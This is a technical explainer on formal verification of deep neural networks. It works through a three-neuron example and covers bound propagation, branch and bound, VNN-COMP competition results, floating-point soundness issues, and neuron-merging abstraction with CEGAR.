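# Ensuring that deep neural networks behave correctly: runtime monitoring, shielding, abstraction, size reduction and quantitative verification

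## What it means for a neural network to be correct

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines its behaviour by adjusting its numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers then rely on the network to behave well on inputs outside that set. Such networks recognise road signs and pedestrians for cars, set the sending rate of Internet traffic and, in a prototype system, advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Their mistakes range from harmless to potentially fatal, and engineers cannot tell which ones a network will make by reading its weights.

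Formal methods, the branch of computer science that checks hardware and software by mathematical proof, offers several techniques for ensuring that deep neural networks behave correctly. Papers in the field tend to list these techniques together. For example, *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) names monitoring and shielding, quantitative verification, abstraction and size reduction in a single sentence. But the techniques serve very different purposes. Anyone who has to vouch for a network, or judge whether someone else has vouched for it properly, needs to distinguish those purposes, and must first define what "correct" means.

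### A network small enough to check by hand

Values enter a network at its input layer and move through it one layer at a time. Each neuron multiplies the values from the preceding layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Most verification methods assume the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For a given input, a ReLU neuron is either on, passing a positive sum on unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write the computation of layer i in *Reluplex* as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i lists the layer's values, W_i its weights and B_i its biases.

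Three neurons are enough for a running example:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, so the input region is the unit square, [0,1] × [0,1]. All the weights are 1 or −1, only the third neuron has a bias (−3), and the output is the sum of the three neurons.

For the input (0.8, 0.4), the first neuron receives 0.4 and outputs 0.4. The second receives −0.4 and the third receives −1.8, so both output 0, and N(0.8, 0.4) = 0.4. For the input (1, 0), the three neurons receive 1, −1 and −2, so N(1, 0) = 1.

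Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, and N should output how far apart their readings are. Then both of these outputs are correct.

### Properties, proofs and counterexamples

A property consists of a precondition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must satisfy whenever the precondition holds. For example, two properties of N with the unit square as precondition are "the output is at most 0.5" and "the output is at most 1".

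The input (1, 0) satisfies the precondition but produces an output of 1, and this single counterexample is enough to show that the network violates the 0.5 limit. Both inputs worked out above respect the limit of 1, but the square contains infinitely many others, so proving that the limit always holds requires an argument that covers all of them at once rather than testing them one by one.

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan et al., 2024) describes a verifier as a program that takes a network N, a precondition P and an output condition Q, and determines whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). Q usually describes the *bad* outputs, for instance N(x) > 0.5. The answer SAT (satisfiable) therefore comes with a counterexample, while UNSAT (unsatisfiable), the desired result, means that no counterexample exists, which proves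 the property.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as declaring every true property true. Under that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and declares the property true when it finds none is complete but unsound.

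A complete verifier settles every case given enough time, but that time can be impractically long. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. In practice, tools run with a time limit and sometimes stop without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how current tools perform on tasks that each consist of a property, a network and a timeout. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers penalised it for one incorrect result and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Even when an algorithm is sound, the program that implements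 it can have bugs.

The proof also concerns a function over exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to deliberately build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave in one particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The problem is milder in ordinary networks. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit may pass or fail depending on the numerical details of the execution.

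### Why some rules are easy to write and others are not

All of this requires a property worth proving, which someone can usually write for control tasks. The aircraft system ACAS Xu takes five numbers describing the positions, courses and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five advisories. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Each input is a physical quantity, so "far enough away" can be written as an inequality.

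An image network may take in 150,000 pixel values, and no inequality over those values picks out the images that contain a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which analyzes the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, compares two similar-looking requirements. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" has a precise meaning, and a conventional program with radar or laser sensors can meet it, but "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete definition. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Practically all pedestrians are under eight feet tall, but so are dogs and dustbins, so a height limit is not enough to identify a pedestrian.

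Engineers use neural networks for perception because a network does not need an explicit specification, which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists as an advantage. So the tasks where networks are most attractive are often ones where nobody can fully state what a verifier should prove.

Partial specifications remain possible. For example, a network that finds a pedestrian in an image should still find one after the whole scene moves one pixel to the right. By far the most popular partial specification is *local robustness*, which requires that the label of a given image stay the same under any small change to its pixel values. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) links its popularity to researchers not having to characterise a set of images. Local robustness still dominates the vision tasks in the 2026 competition,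 but it is a weak guarantee. One group of tasks uses two image classifiers and lets each pixel value change by up to 1/255 of its range. The classifiers label only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, and proving them robust around a hundred chosen images does not improve their accuracy.

More ambitious proposals use a substitute for the missing definition. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulator and aims for proofs that cover every scene the simulator could generate. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces a logical definition of a stop sign with a second network trained to recognise stop signs. Both ideas widen the range of provable properties, but a proof is only as good as the substitute it relies on. If the simulator cannot draw a wheelchair user, a car's network can be proved correct and still fail to detect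 one.

### Three sets of inputs that are easy to confuse

"Does the network work on the inputs it will meet?" can refer to three different sets.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. The term comes from driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day in its definition. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

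The *training distribution* is the source, usually known only through samples, that produced the training data. An input from elsewhere is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the network and Ω(x) is the true answer for x. Networks with different weights will probably have different scopes, even if they were trained on the same data.

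Ideally, the training data would represent the ODD and the network would be correct throughout the ODD. In practice, even the training data and the ODD can differ. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of runway images in which only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images were inside the ODD.

The gap between training distribution and model scope matters most for safety. A model can be right on inputs outside its training distribution and wrong on inputs within it. Guérin and colleagues took an image classifier that labels 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly and increased the brightness of the images. At the strongest setting, well away from the training data, its accuracy fell to 37.9%. But it correctly classified one very over-bright image of a cat, an OOD input. It misclassified an unaltered test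 image of a frog, which was as in-distribution as a test image can be, and 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

Suppose N's training data all came from the unit square, so that (1.4, 1.2) and (2, 2) are both OOD. At (1.4, 1.2), N outputs 0.2, which is the correct distance between the readings. At (2, 2), the third neuron switches on because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and N outputs 1 instead of 0, even though the readings are equal.

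Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are different tasks. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts everything else. In at least half of their experiments with images of unfamiliar classes, it accepted more than 7% of the inputs that the classifier got wrong. It is also unclear what "perfect" should mean when inputs change gradually. At a milder brightness setting, the classifier was still right 80% of the time, and the definition of OOD does not specify whether those images already count as OOD.

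An assurer most wants to know the model scope, but computing it requires the correct answer for every possible input, and having those answers would make the network unnecessary. The available methods therefore use substitutes, and the choice of substitute determines what kind of guarantee they give.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A *guarantee over a region* covers every input that satisfies the precondition, however rarely it occurs and whether or not anything like it appeared in training. It therefore covers OOD inputs inside the region, but no inputs outside it. For example, a proof that N never exceeds 1 on the unit square would cover even the points in the square that rarely occur, but it would not apply to (3, 3), where N outputs 3.

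A *guarantee with a probability* bounds how often a property fails when inputs follow a stated distribution. For instance, N exceeds 0.5 on at most 30% of inputs drawn uniformly from the square. This bound stops being informative once the distribution changes. If one sensor breaks and the readings cluster around (1, 0), nearly every input violates the limit, even though N and the square have not changed. Such a bound helps with OOD inputs only if the stated distribution already includes them in realistic proportions.

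An *empirical detection rate* is the share of errors that a method caught on some test data. It is not a guarantee. Guérin and colleagues tested one monitor on 54 combinations of network and test data, and its better version caught 77% of the errors on average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The average is useful for comparing monitors, but with that much variation it is a poor prediction of the rate on a new combination, and a worse one of the rate in deployment.

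### Before deployment and during operation

Before deployment, an engineer can spend hours on a single property, examine a whole region of inputs, and retrain or discard the network if the result is bad. But someone has to choose the region or the distribution in advance.

A component that works at runtime has access to the actual input, even if nobody foresaw it. It must accept or reject an output before the system acts, and after a rejection the system must fall back on a human, a simpler controller or a safe stop, if one is available. False alarms also make the system less available. Dario and colleagues therefore treat runtime monitors as an addition to verification before deployment, which seems right.

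The questions that the individual methods answer are these. The first five belong to the time before deployment.

- Verification: does the property hold for every input in the region?
- Abstraction: can a simpler network stand in for the original in the proof?
- Size reduction: can a smaller network replace the original without losing the behaviour that matters?
- Quantitative verification: how often does the property fail under a stated distribution?
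- Selection by agreement: which of several trained networks is most likely to cope with inputs outside the training data?
- Runtime monitoring: should the system accept the network's output for the input it has just received?
- Shielding: would the action that the network has chosen break a safety rule, and if so, what should the system do instead?

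## Proving a property before deployment

Most current verifiers work the same way. The user writes a property, and the tool searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the network's outputs. If those bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again on each.

### Writing the property

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, write the statement that a verifier must prove or refute as

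∀x: φ_X(x) → φ_Y(N(x))

Here φ_X is the precondition and φ_Y the output condition. The example is a local robustness property for a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Its precondition also requires every pixel value to be within the range possible in a real picture. Without that requirement, a verifier could return an impossible picture as a counterexample, such as one with pixels darker than black.

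Many tools accept only simple output conditions, so users often build the condition into the network. For a classifier, Szász and colleagues add a final layer that subtracts each class's score from the score of the correct class. The property then becomes "every output is at least 0".

The same trick works for the running example N. The distance between the two readings is |x1 − x2| = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), so a slightly larger network can compute

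D(x1, x2) = N(x1, x2) − |x1 − x2|

"D is always 0" is a complete statement of what N should do. Very few real tasks allow one.

### Searching for a counterexample

Searching for a violation takes little compute, so tools usually try it first. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from some input, moves it in the direction that pushes the output towards a violation, and brings it back into the region whenever it leaves.

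A search for a counterexample to the property "N is at most 0.5" might start at (0.8, 0.4), where N outputs 0.4. Only the first neuron is on, so raising x1 and lowering x2 increases the output. A step of 0.2 in each coordinate leads to (1, 0.2), where N outputs 0.8, which refutes the property. Another step would lead to (1.2, 0), which is outside the square, so the tool moves the point back to (1, 0), where N reaches its maximum on the square. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) never moves, because the first two neurons receive exactly 0 and standard software treats the slope of ReLU as 0 there. Tools therefore restart the search from many points.

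Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but failing to find one proves very little. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a result that illustrates this. The tool SobolBox samples inputs, searches further around the most extreme outputs, and declares a property true if the outputs it has seen stay within the limit. For 1,080 properties of two small text classifiers, each with 128 hidden neurons, the official tables list 795 proofs by SobolBox. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 1,080 and found that only 433 were true, so at least 362 of SobolBox's "proofs" were wrong.

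### Bounding the outputs

*Interval bound propagation* is the simplest way to get limits that hold for every input. It replaces each value in the network with a range guaranteed to contain it.

On the unit square, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron. The third receives a value between −3 and −1, so it always outputs 0. Adding the ranges puts N between 0 and 2. This proves that N is at most 2 but not that N is at most 1.5, even though N never exceeds 1 on the square.

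The bound is loose because intervals treat the neurons as independent. To output 2, N would need the input (1, 0) for its first neuron and (0, 1) for its second at the same time.

Interval propagation is a form of *abstract interpretation*, which computes with sets of values instead of single values and can replace complicated sets with simpler ones. The simpler set is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every output the network can produce and possibly others. If every output in the set satisfies the property, so does the network. If some don't, the network may still satisfy the property, because it may never produce those outputs. For example, the range from 0 to 2 doesn't show that N ever exceeds 1.5. Abstract interpretation simplifies the sets of values, whereas merging neurons simplifies the network itself.

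Better bounds keep track of how the neurons depend on each other. *Linear bound propagation*, the basis of the CROWN family of tools, encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron receives a value z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

For N, let z = x1 − x2, which ranges from −1 to 1. The first neuron's output is at most (z + 1)/2. The second neuron receives −z, so its output is at most (1 − z)/2. Adding these bounds cancels z and gives N ≤ 1, so linear bounds prove both "at most 1.5" and "at most 1" straight away.

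The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound is N ≥ z, which only guarantees that N is at least −1. Equal slopes give N ≥ 0, the best possible bound. α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes automatically. In a deeper network, the tool substitutes the lines layer by layer, starting from the output, until the bound depends only on the inputs.

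*Zonotopes* track dependence through shared symbols that each range from −1 to 1. Here x1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε2, so the difference z = 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 is exact. ReLU is not linear, so each neuron that could be either on or off gets a new symbol to cover the error:

first neuron: 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε3

second neuron: −0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε4

The sum is 0.5 + 0.25ε3 + 0.25ε4, which again lies between 0 and 1.

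*Star sets* also allow linear constraints on the symbols, so a tool can cut a set exactly where a neuron switches on, though it then has more sets to process. The tool NNV can use star sets to compute every counterexample to a false property. For "N is at most 0.5", the counterexamples form two triangles, one in the corner of the square at (1, 0) and one in the corner at (0, 1).

### Splitting the problem

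Splitting the input region can make even crude interval bounds precise enough to prove a property. The diagonal x1 = x2 divides the unit square into two halves. Where x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron never receives a positive value, so it outputs 0. The first outputs at most 1, so N is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half. This proves that N is at most 1.5 on the whole square, which interval bounds could not prove without the split.

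*Branch and bound* automates this. The tool bounds the outputs, drops every piece on which the bounds prove the property, splits the remaining pieces and repeats until no pieces are left or it finds a counterexample. It can split the range of an input, which works well when there are few inputs, or split a neuron into "on" and "off" cases. For ReLU networks, splitting on neurons always finishes in principle, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and linear programming gives an exact answer.

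Linear bounds need splitting too. An example is the property "D is always 0", which is the complete specification of N. The network for D contains N's first two neurons twice, once added and once subtracted, and a tool that bounds each copy separately can only prove that D lies between −1 and 1. After the split, N and the true distance both equal x1 − x2 in one half and x2 − x1 in the other. They cancel, so D = 0 in both halves and N is correct on the entire unit square.

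The July 2026 competition gives some idea of how much splitting helps in practice. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient search, then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor (GPU), so the lack of splitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a simple search seems to be enough to disprove most of the false properties, while most of the true ones take more work to prove.

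Branch and bound may compute bounds for the same network thousands of times, so the speed of each pass matters. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that much of the work in each pass depends only on how the neurons are connected, not on the weights or the input region. Their system, Scepter, does that work once and generates a program to reuse for every later pass. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the bounds.

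On GPUs, Scepter ran 11.9 to 44.4 times faster than Neuton, the system it extends, depending on the type of analysis. For DeepPoly, a widely used form of linear bounds, it was 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN uses. It also completed DeepPoly on an image network with 13.6 million neurons, while no competing implementation handled more than about 968,000. Completing the analysis only means returning bounds, which may be too loose on such a large network to prove anything useful. In a more telling test, which used splitting and allowed 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same procedure with auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

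### Why no tool is fast on every problem

Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with n neurons has up to 2^n combinations. The network N has eight combinations, and two of them cover the whole unit square apart from the diagonal. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds rule out most of them, but no known method does so quickly for every network.

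The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues explains why. They showed that ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The competition has a set of tasks built on the same idea. In a simple version of the encoding, 1 means true and 0 means false, and the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such neuron per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

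An input such as 0.5 stands for neither true nor false, so a second output rules such inputs out by adding up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 when its variable is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Some input then makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and so every problem in NP. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that a single hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard.

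NP-completeness does not determine how slow the worst case must be. Arguments that it takes exponential time usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, which removed that support in October 2026. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables.

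The algorithm changes little for someone running a verifier. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, and the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Applying the algorithm to a network with numerical weights would also require translating the network into 3-SAT, which would normally take far more variables than the network has neurons.

### What current tools can settle

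The yearly competition VNN-COMP groups related tasks into benchmarks. In 2025 it had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. Even with this penalty, a guess with a 95% chance of being right would gain points on average. The organisers scaled the best result on each benchmark to 100 before adding up the scores, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counted as much as one with 1,080.

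The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks, 6 extended benchmarks and 13 tools. The table covers the regular tracks. The tasks changed between the two years, so a difference between the columns does not show that a tool got better or worse.

| Tool | 2025: place and tasks settled (of 2,699) | 2026: place and tasks settled (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st, 2,575 (95%) | 1st, 3,164 (94%) |
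| Vibecheck | did not take part | 2nd, 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 3rd, 2,092 (78%) | 3rd, 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2nd, 2,437 (90%) | 4th, 2,637 (78%) |
| NNV | 5th, 1,101 (41%) | 5th, 1,991 (59%) |
| CORA | 4th, 1,872 (69%) | 6th, 1,776 (53%) |
| nnenum | 6th, 1,596 (59%) | 11th, 1,378 (41%) |
| SobolBox | 7th, 1,439 (53%) | 12th, 559 (17%) |

Surprisingly, the organisers recorded no incorrect result for Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

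A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2025 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (weights and biases), and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its tasks. It settled only 125 of the 200 tasks for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Part of the reason is that some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the transformer benchmark leaves out images that a thorough PGD search or simple linear bounds can handle.

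Verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has improved. Checking their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

α,β-CROWN settled every task on the two text classifiers that misled SobolBox, but in 60% of cases it did so by finding a counterexample, which means the classifier violated the property. One of these classifiers is supposed to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot.

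Proofs also deserve less trust than counterexamples, because competition tools can currently report a proof without providing evidence that can be checked. One 2025 benchmark consisted entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of its 50 properties and CORA for 18, and the official scoring gave them points for these. On another benchmark, NNV came first with 190 proofs, but 19 of them counted as wrong when the organisers recounted with a tolerance of 10^−6 for checking counterexamples. The reason may be that NNV includes a statistical component that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, running two unrelated verifiers on an important property seems a sensible precaution.

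### How a correct proof can still mislead

Even a flawless proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. On the unit square, N's output is at most 1, but so is the output of a broken network that always returns 0. The broken network also satisfies "at most 0.5", which N violates, so someone who judged the two networks by these properties alone would choose the broken one.

A property of the network may also be the wrong thing to prove when the concern is the system around it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop competition, in which a network steers a simulated physical system and each of its decisions affects its next input. In one problem, a controller with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead brakes, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds.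 To do this, it must follow a whole set of possible states through about 50 decisions, and the imprecision at each step carries into the next.

This is much closer to what an assurer wants to know, but the controllers in such problems are tiny compared with image networks. The proof also relies on the equations of motion being correct. Four tools took part in 2026, on 12 problems, and the organisers deliberately do not rank the tools.

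A proof can cover a region too small to matter in practice. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the 100 properties in 2025. No real robot holds its camera that still, so these proofs show that the method works but give almost no evidence about how the robot will behave. The proof that "D is always 0" for N is limited in the same way, because the property holds on the unit square but fails at (2, 2).

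The difference between real-number arithmetic and the deployed computer's arithmetic depends on the order of operations as well as on the choice between single and double precision. In double precision with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers are unsound. Careful rounding inside the verifier can fix that problem, but Szász and colleagues proved that it does not guarantee how the deployed network behaves. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding always produces a range that contains the exact real-number result. To guarantee that the range also contains the deployed network's result, the verifier must identify which order of additions gives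 the most extreme value.

The competition organisers ran into a mild form of this in 2025, when the same counterexample violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 they specified a single reference environment for checking counterexamples, which makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't guarantee that they hold on other machines.

A safety margin is a reasonable defence against rounding errors if nobody has tampered with the network. N reaches exactly 1 at (1, 0), so a limit of 1 leaves no room for these errors, while a limit of 1.5 leaves plenty. A margin does not help against a network built to misbehave in one particular environment, because the verifier would then have to model the environment. Fixed-point arithmetic may make this easier because its rounding errors have a known bound.

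### Proofs and unfamiliar inputs

Most robustness proofs cover small boxes around known images. These boxes contain some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, since an image with a little random noise in every pixel is unlike anything a camera produces. But they contain hardly any of the unfamiliar inputs that worry engineers, such as images of fog or a new kind of vehicle, because those are usually far from every known image.

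Researchers often summarise such proofs as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues report a network, trained to be easy to verify, that labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 66.0% for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the range, and the verifier α,β-CROWN left another 6.6% of the images undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Although the proof for each image is exact, the 66.0% describes only this test set, and the share could be much lower for images from a different source.

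Running the verifier on each new image after deployment does not solve this either, because it can prove that the label stays the same around the image but not that the label is right. A network that misclassifies a frog as a cat with high confidence may make the same error on every image in the box.

A proof covers more inputs when its region does not depend on samples, as with the ranges of distances, angles and speeds in the ACAS Xu properties. Another set of competition tasks covers the entire bounded state space of a control problem. For images, one benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier to generate slanted versions of a given digit, and each property covers every version the generator can produce within a chosen range. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 65 of the benchmark's 72 properties and refuted the other seven.

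Slanting is a realistic change that a small pixel box would not cover. But someone had to think of slanting first and then train a generator that imitates it well. A verifier can handle only the out-of-distribution inputs that someone has described in advance.

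## Merging neurons to make proofs easier

One way to limit the number of on/off combinations a verifier may face is to verify a smaller network instead. The original network stays deployed unchanged, and the smaller one is used only for the proof.

Suppose the property is that N's output never exceeds a limit c. If a smaller network M satisfies M(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x in the region, then a proof that M's output never exceeds c there also proves the property for N. Such an M is called an over-approximation of N. Because M is an ordinary network, existing verifiers can check it without modification.

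Engineers can put many other properties in this form by building them into the network, as before. For example, "score 2 is higher than at least one of scores 1 and 3" holds exactly when ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3) is greater than 0. Computing this takes two extra neurons and a sum.

### Merging two neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds the smaller network by merging pairs of neurons in the same layer. When increasing either neuron's value would increase the network's output, the merged neuron gets the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the larger of their two biases. On each outgoing connection, it gets the sum of their two weights.

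In the running example N, the first neuron has incoming weights 1 and −1, and the second has −1 and 1. Both have an outgoing weight of 1. The merged neuron therefore has incoming weights 1 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 2:

M(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

On the unit square, x1 + x2 is at least as large as both x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, so the merged neuron outputs at least as much as either neuron it replaces. M adds this output twice, so M's output is never below N's.

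M's maximum on the square is 4, at (1, 1), which proves that M, and therefore N, is at most 5. Merging loses precision, since N outputs 0 at (1, 1). The merge isn't worth it for a network this small, because simple interval bounds on N already gave a limit of 2.

Merging neurons changes how much computation a proof takes, but the precondition stays the same throughout, so the proof covers exactly the inputs that a direct proof would cover. Merging also does not detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

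The argument that M is never below N assumes that the inputs are not negative, because a larger weight gives a smaller product when the input is negative. At (−1, 0), for example, N outputs 1 but M outputs 0, so M is no longer an over-approximation. Inputs to later layers are never negative because they come from ReLU neurons, but an engineer has to check the inputs to the first hidden layer.

If the sensor readings ranged from −1 to 1, adding 1 to each and adjusting the biases to compensate would solve the problem. The third neuron's bias would become −5, and the merged neuron would compute ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) in terms of the original readings. At (−1, 0), the merged network would output 2, which is above N.

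### Sorting the neurons

Some neurons lower the output when their value rises. The network D from the previous section, which subtracts the true distance |x1 − x2| from N, has two neurons with an outgoing weight of −1. To keep the merged network's output at least as high as D's, the neuron that replaces these two must have a value no higher than either original, so it takes the smaller of their incoming weights for each input. Both weights are then −1, and the merged neuron contributes −2·ReLU(−x1 − x2), which is 0 everywhere on the square. Merging the first two neurons as well gives M again, which reaches 4 on the square even though D is always 0 there.

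In a deeper network, one neuron can feed both a neuron that raises the output and another that lowers it. Elboher and colleagues replace such a neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights but divide the outgoing connections between them. They work backwards from the output, sorting neurons by their effect on the output and by the sign of their outgoing weights. This gives four types, and only neurons of the same type can merge.

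The copies don't change what the network computes, but they can make it up to four times as large. An ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200. Merging as far as possible then leaves at most four neurons in each of its six hidden layers, or 24 in total.

### When the proof fails

The property "N is at most 1.5" is true on the square, but M violates it. A verifier checking M might return the input (1, 1), where M outputs 4. Running N on the same input gives 0, so this is a *spurious counterexample*, an input that violates the property for M but not for the original network. If N had also exceeded 1.5 there, the counterexample would have been genuine and the property false.

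After a spurious counterexample, the method splits a merged neuron to make the network more precise, a step called *refinement*, and the verifier tries again. Splitting M's merged neuron restores N, so for this property the verifier still has to check N, and the attempt on M was wasted.

In larger networks, there may be several neurons to split off, and the spurious counterexample can help choose one. Suppose we start by merging all three neurons of N, which gives 3·ReLU(x1 + x2). This network outputs 6 at (1, 1), so we can't yet use it to prove even "at most 5". Elboher and colleagues score each original neuron by multiplying the amount that merging changed one of its incoming weights by the gap between its value and the merged neuron's value at the counterexample. They then split off the neuron with the highest score.

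At (1, 1) the merged neuron outputs 2 and the original neurons all output 0, so the second number is 2 for each of them. The largest weight change is 2 for the first and second neurons. For the third it is 3, if the bias counts as a weight, because merging raised the bias from −3 to 0. Multiplying the two numbers gives scores of 4, 4 and 6. Splitting off the third neuron, which has the highest score, gives M, which is enough to prove the property.

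This loop is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), a standard technique for verifying conventional systems. It ends if the verifier always returns an answer, because each refinement undoes some merging and never adds any. In the worst case, it ends with the full sorted network, which may be four times as large as the original.

### The first experiments

Elboher and colleagues added merging to Marabou, a complete verifier descended from Reluplex. They tested two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Marabou settled 58 of the 90 queries with merging and 35 without it. On the queries that both versions settled, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds, almost 18 hours, to 1,045 seconds.

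The networks on which these queries were finally settled had an average of 385 neurons, more than the 310 in the originals (counting inputs and outputs). According to the paper, they were easier to verify despite their size because many of the original neurons were still merged.

Merging did less well on 900 local robustness queries for the same networks, settling 805 while Marabou alone settled 893. But on the queries that both settled, the median time was 0.026 seconds with merging and 15.07 seconds without it. So merging was very fast when a coarse network was good enough, and sometimes failed to finish otherwise. Running both versions side by side would have been sensible.

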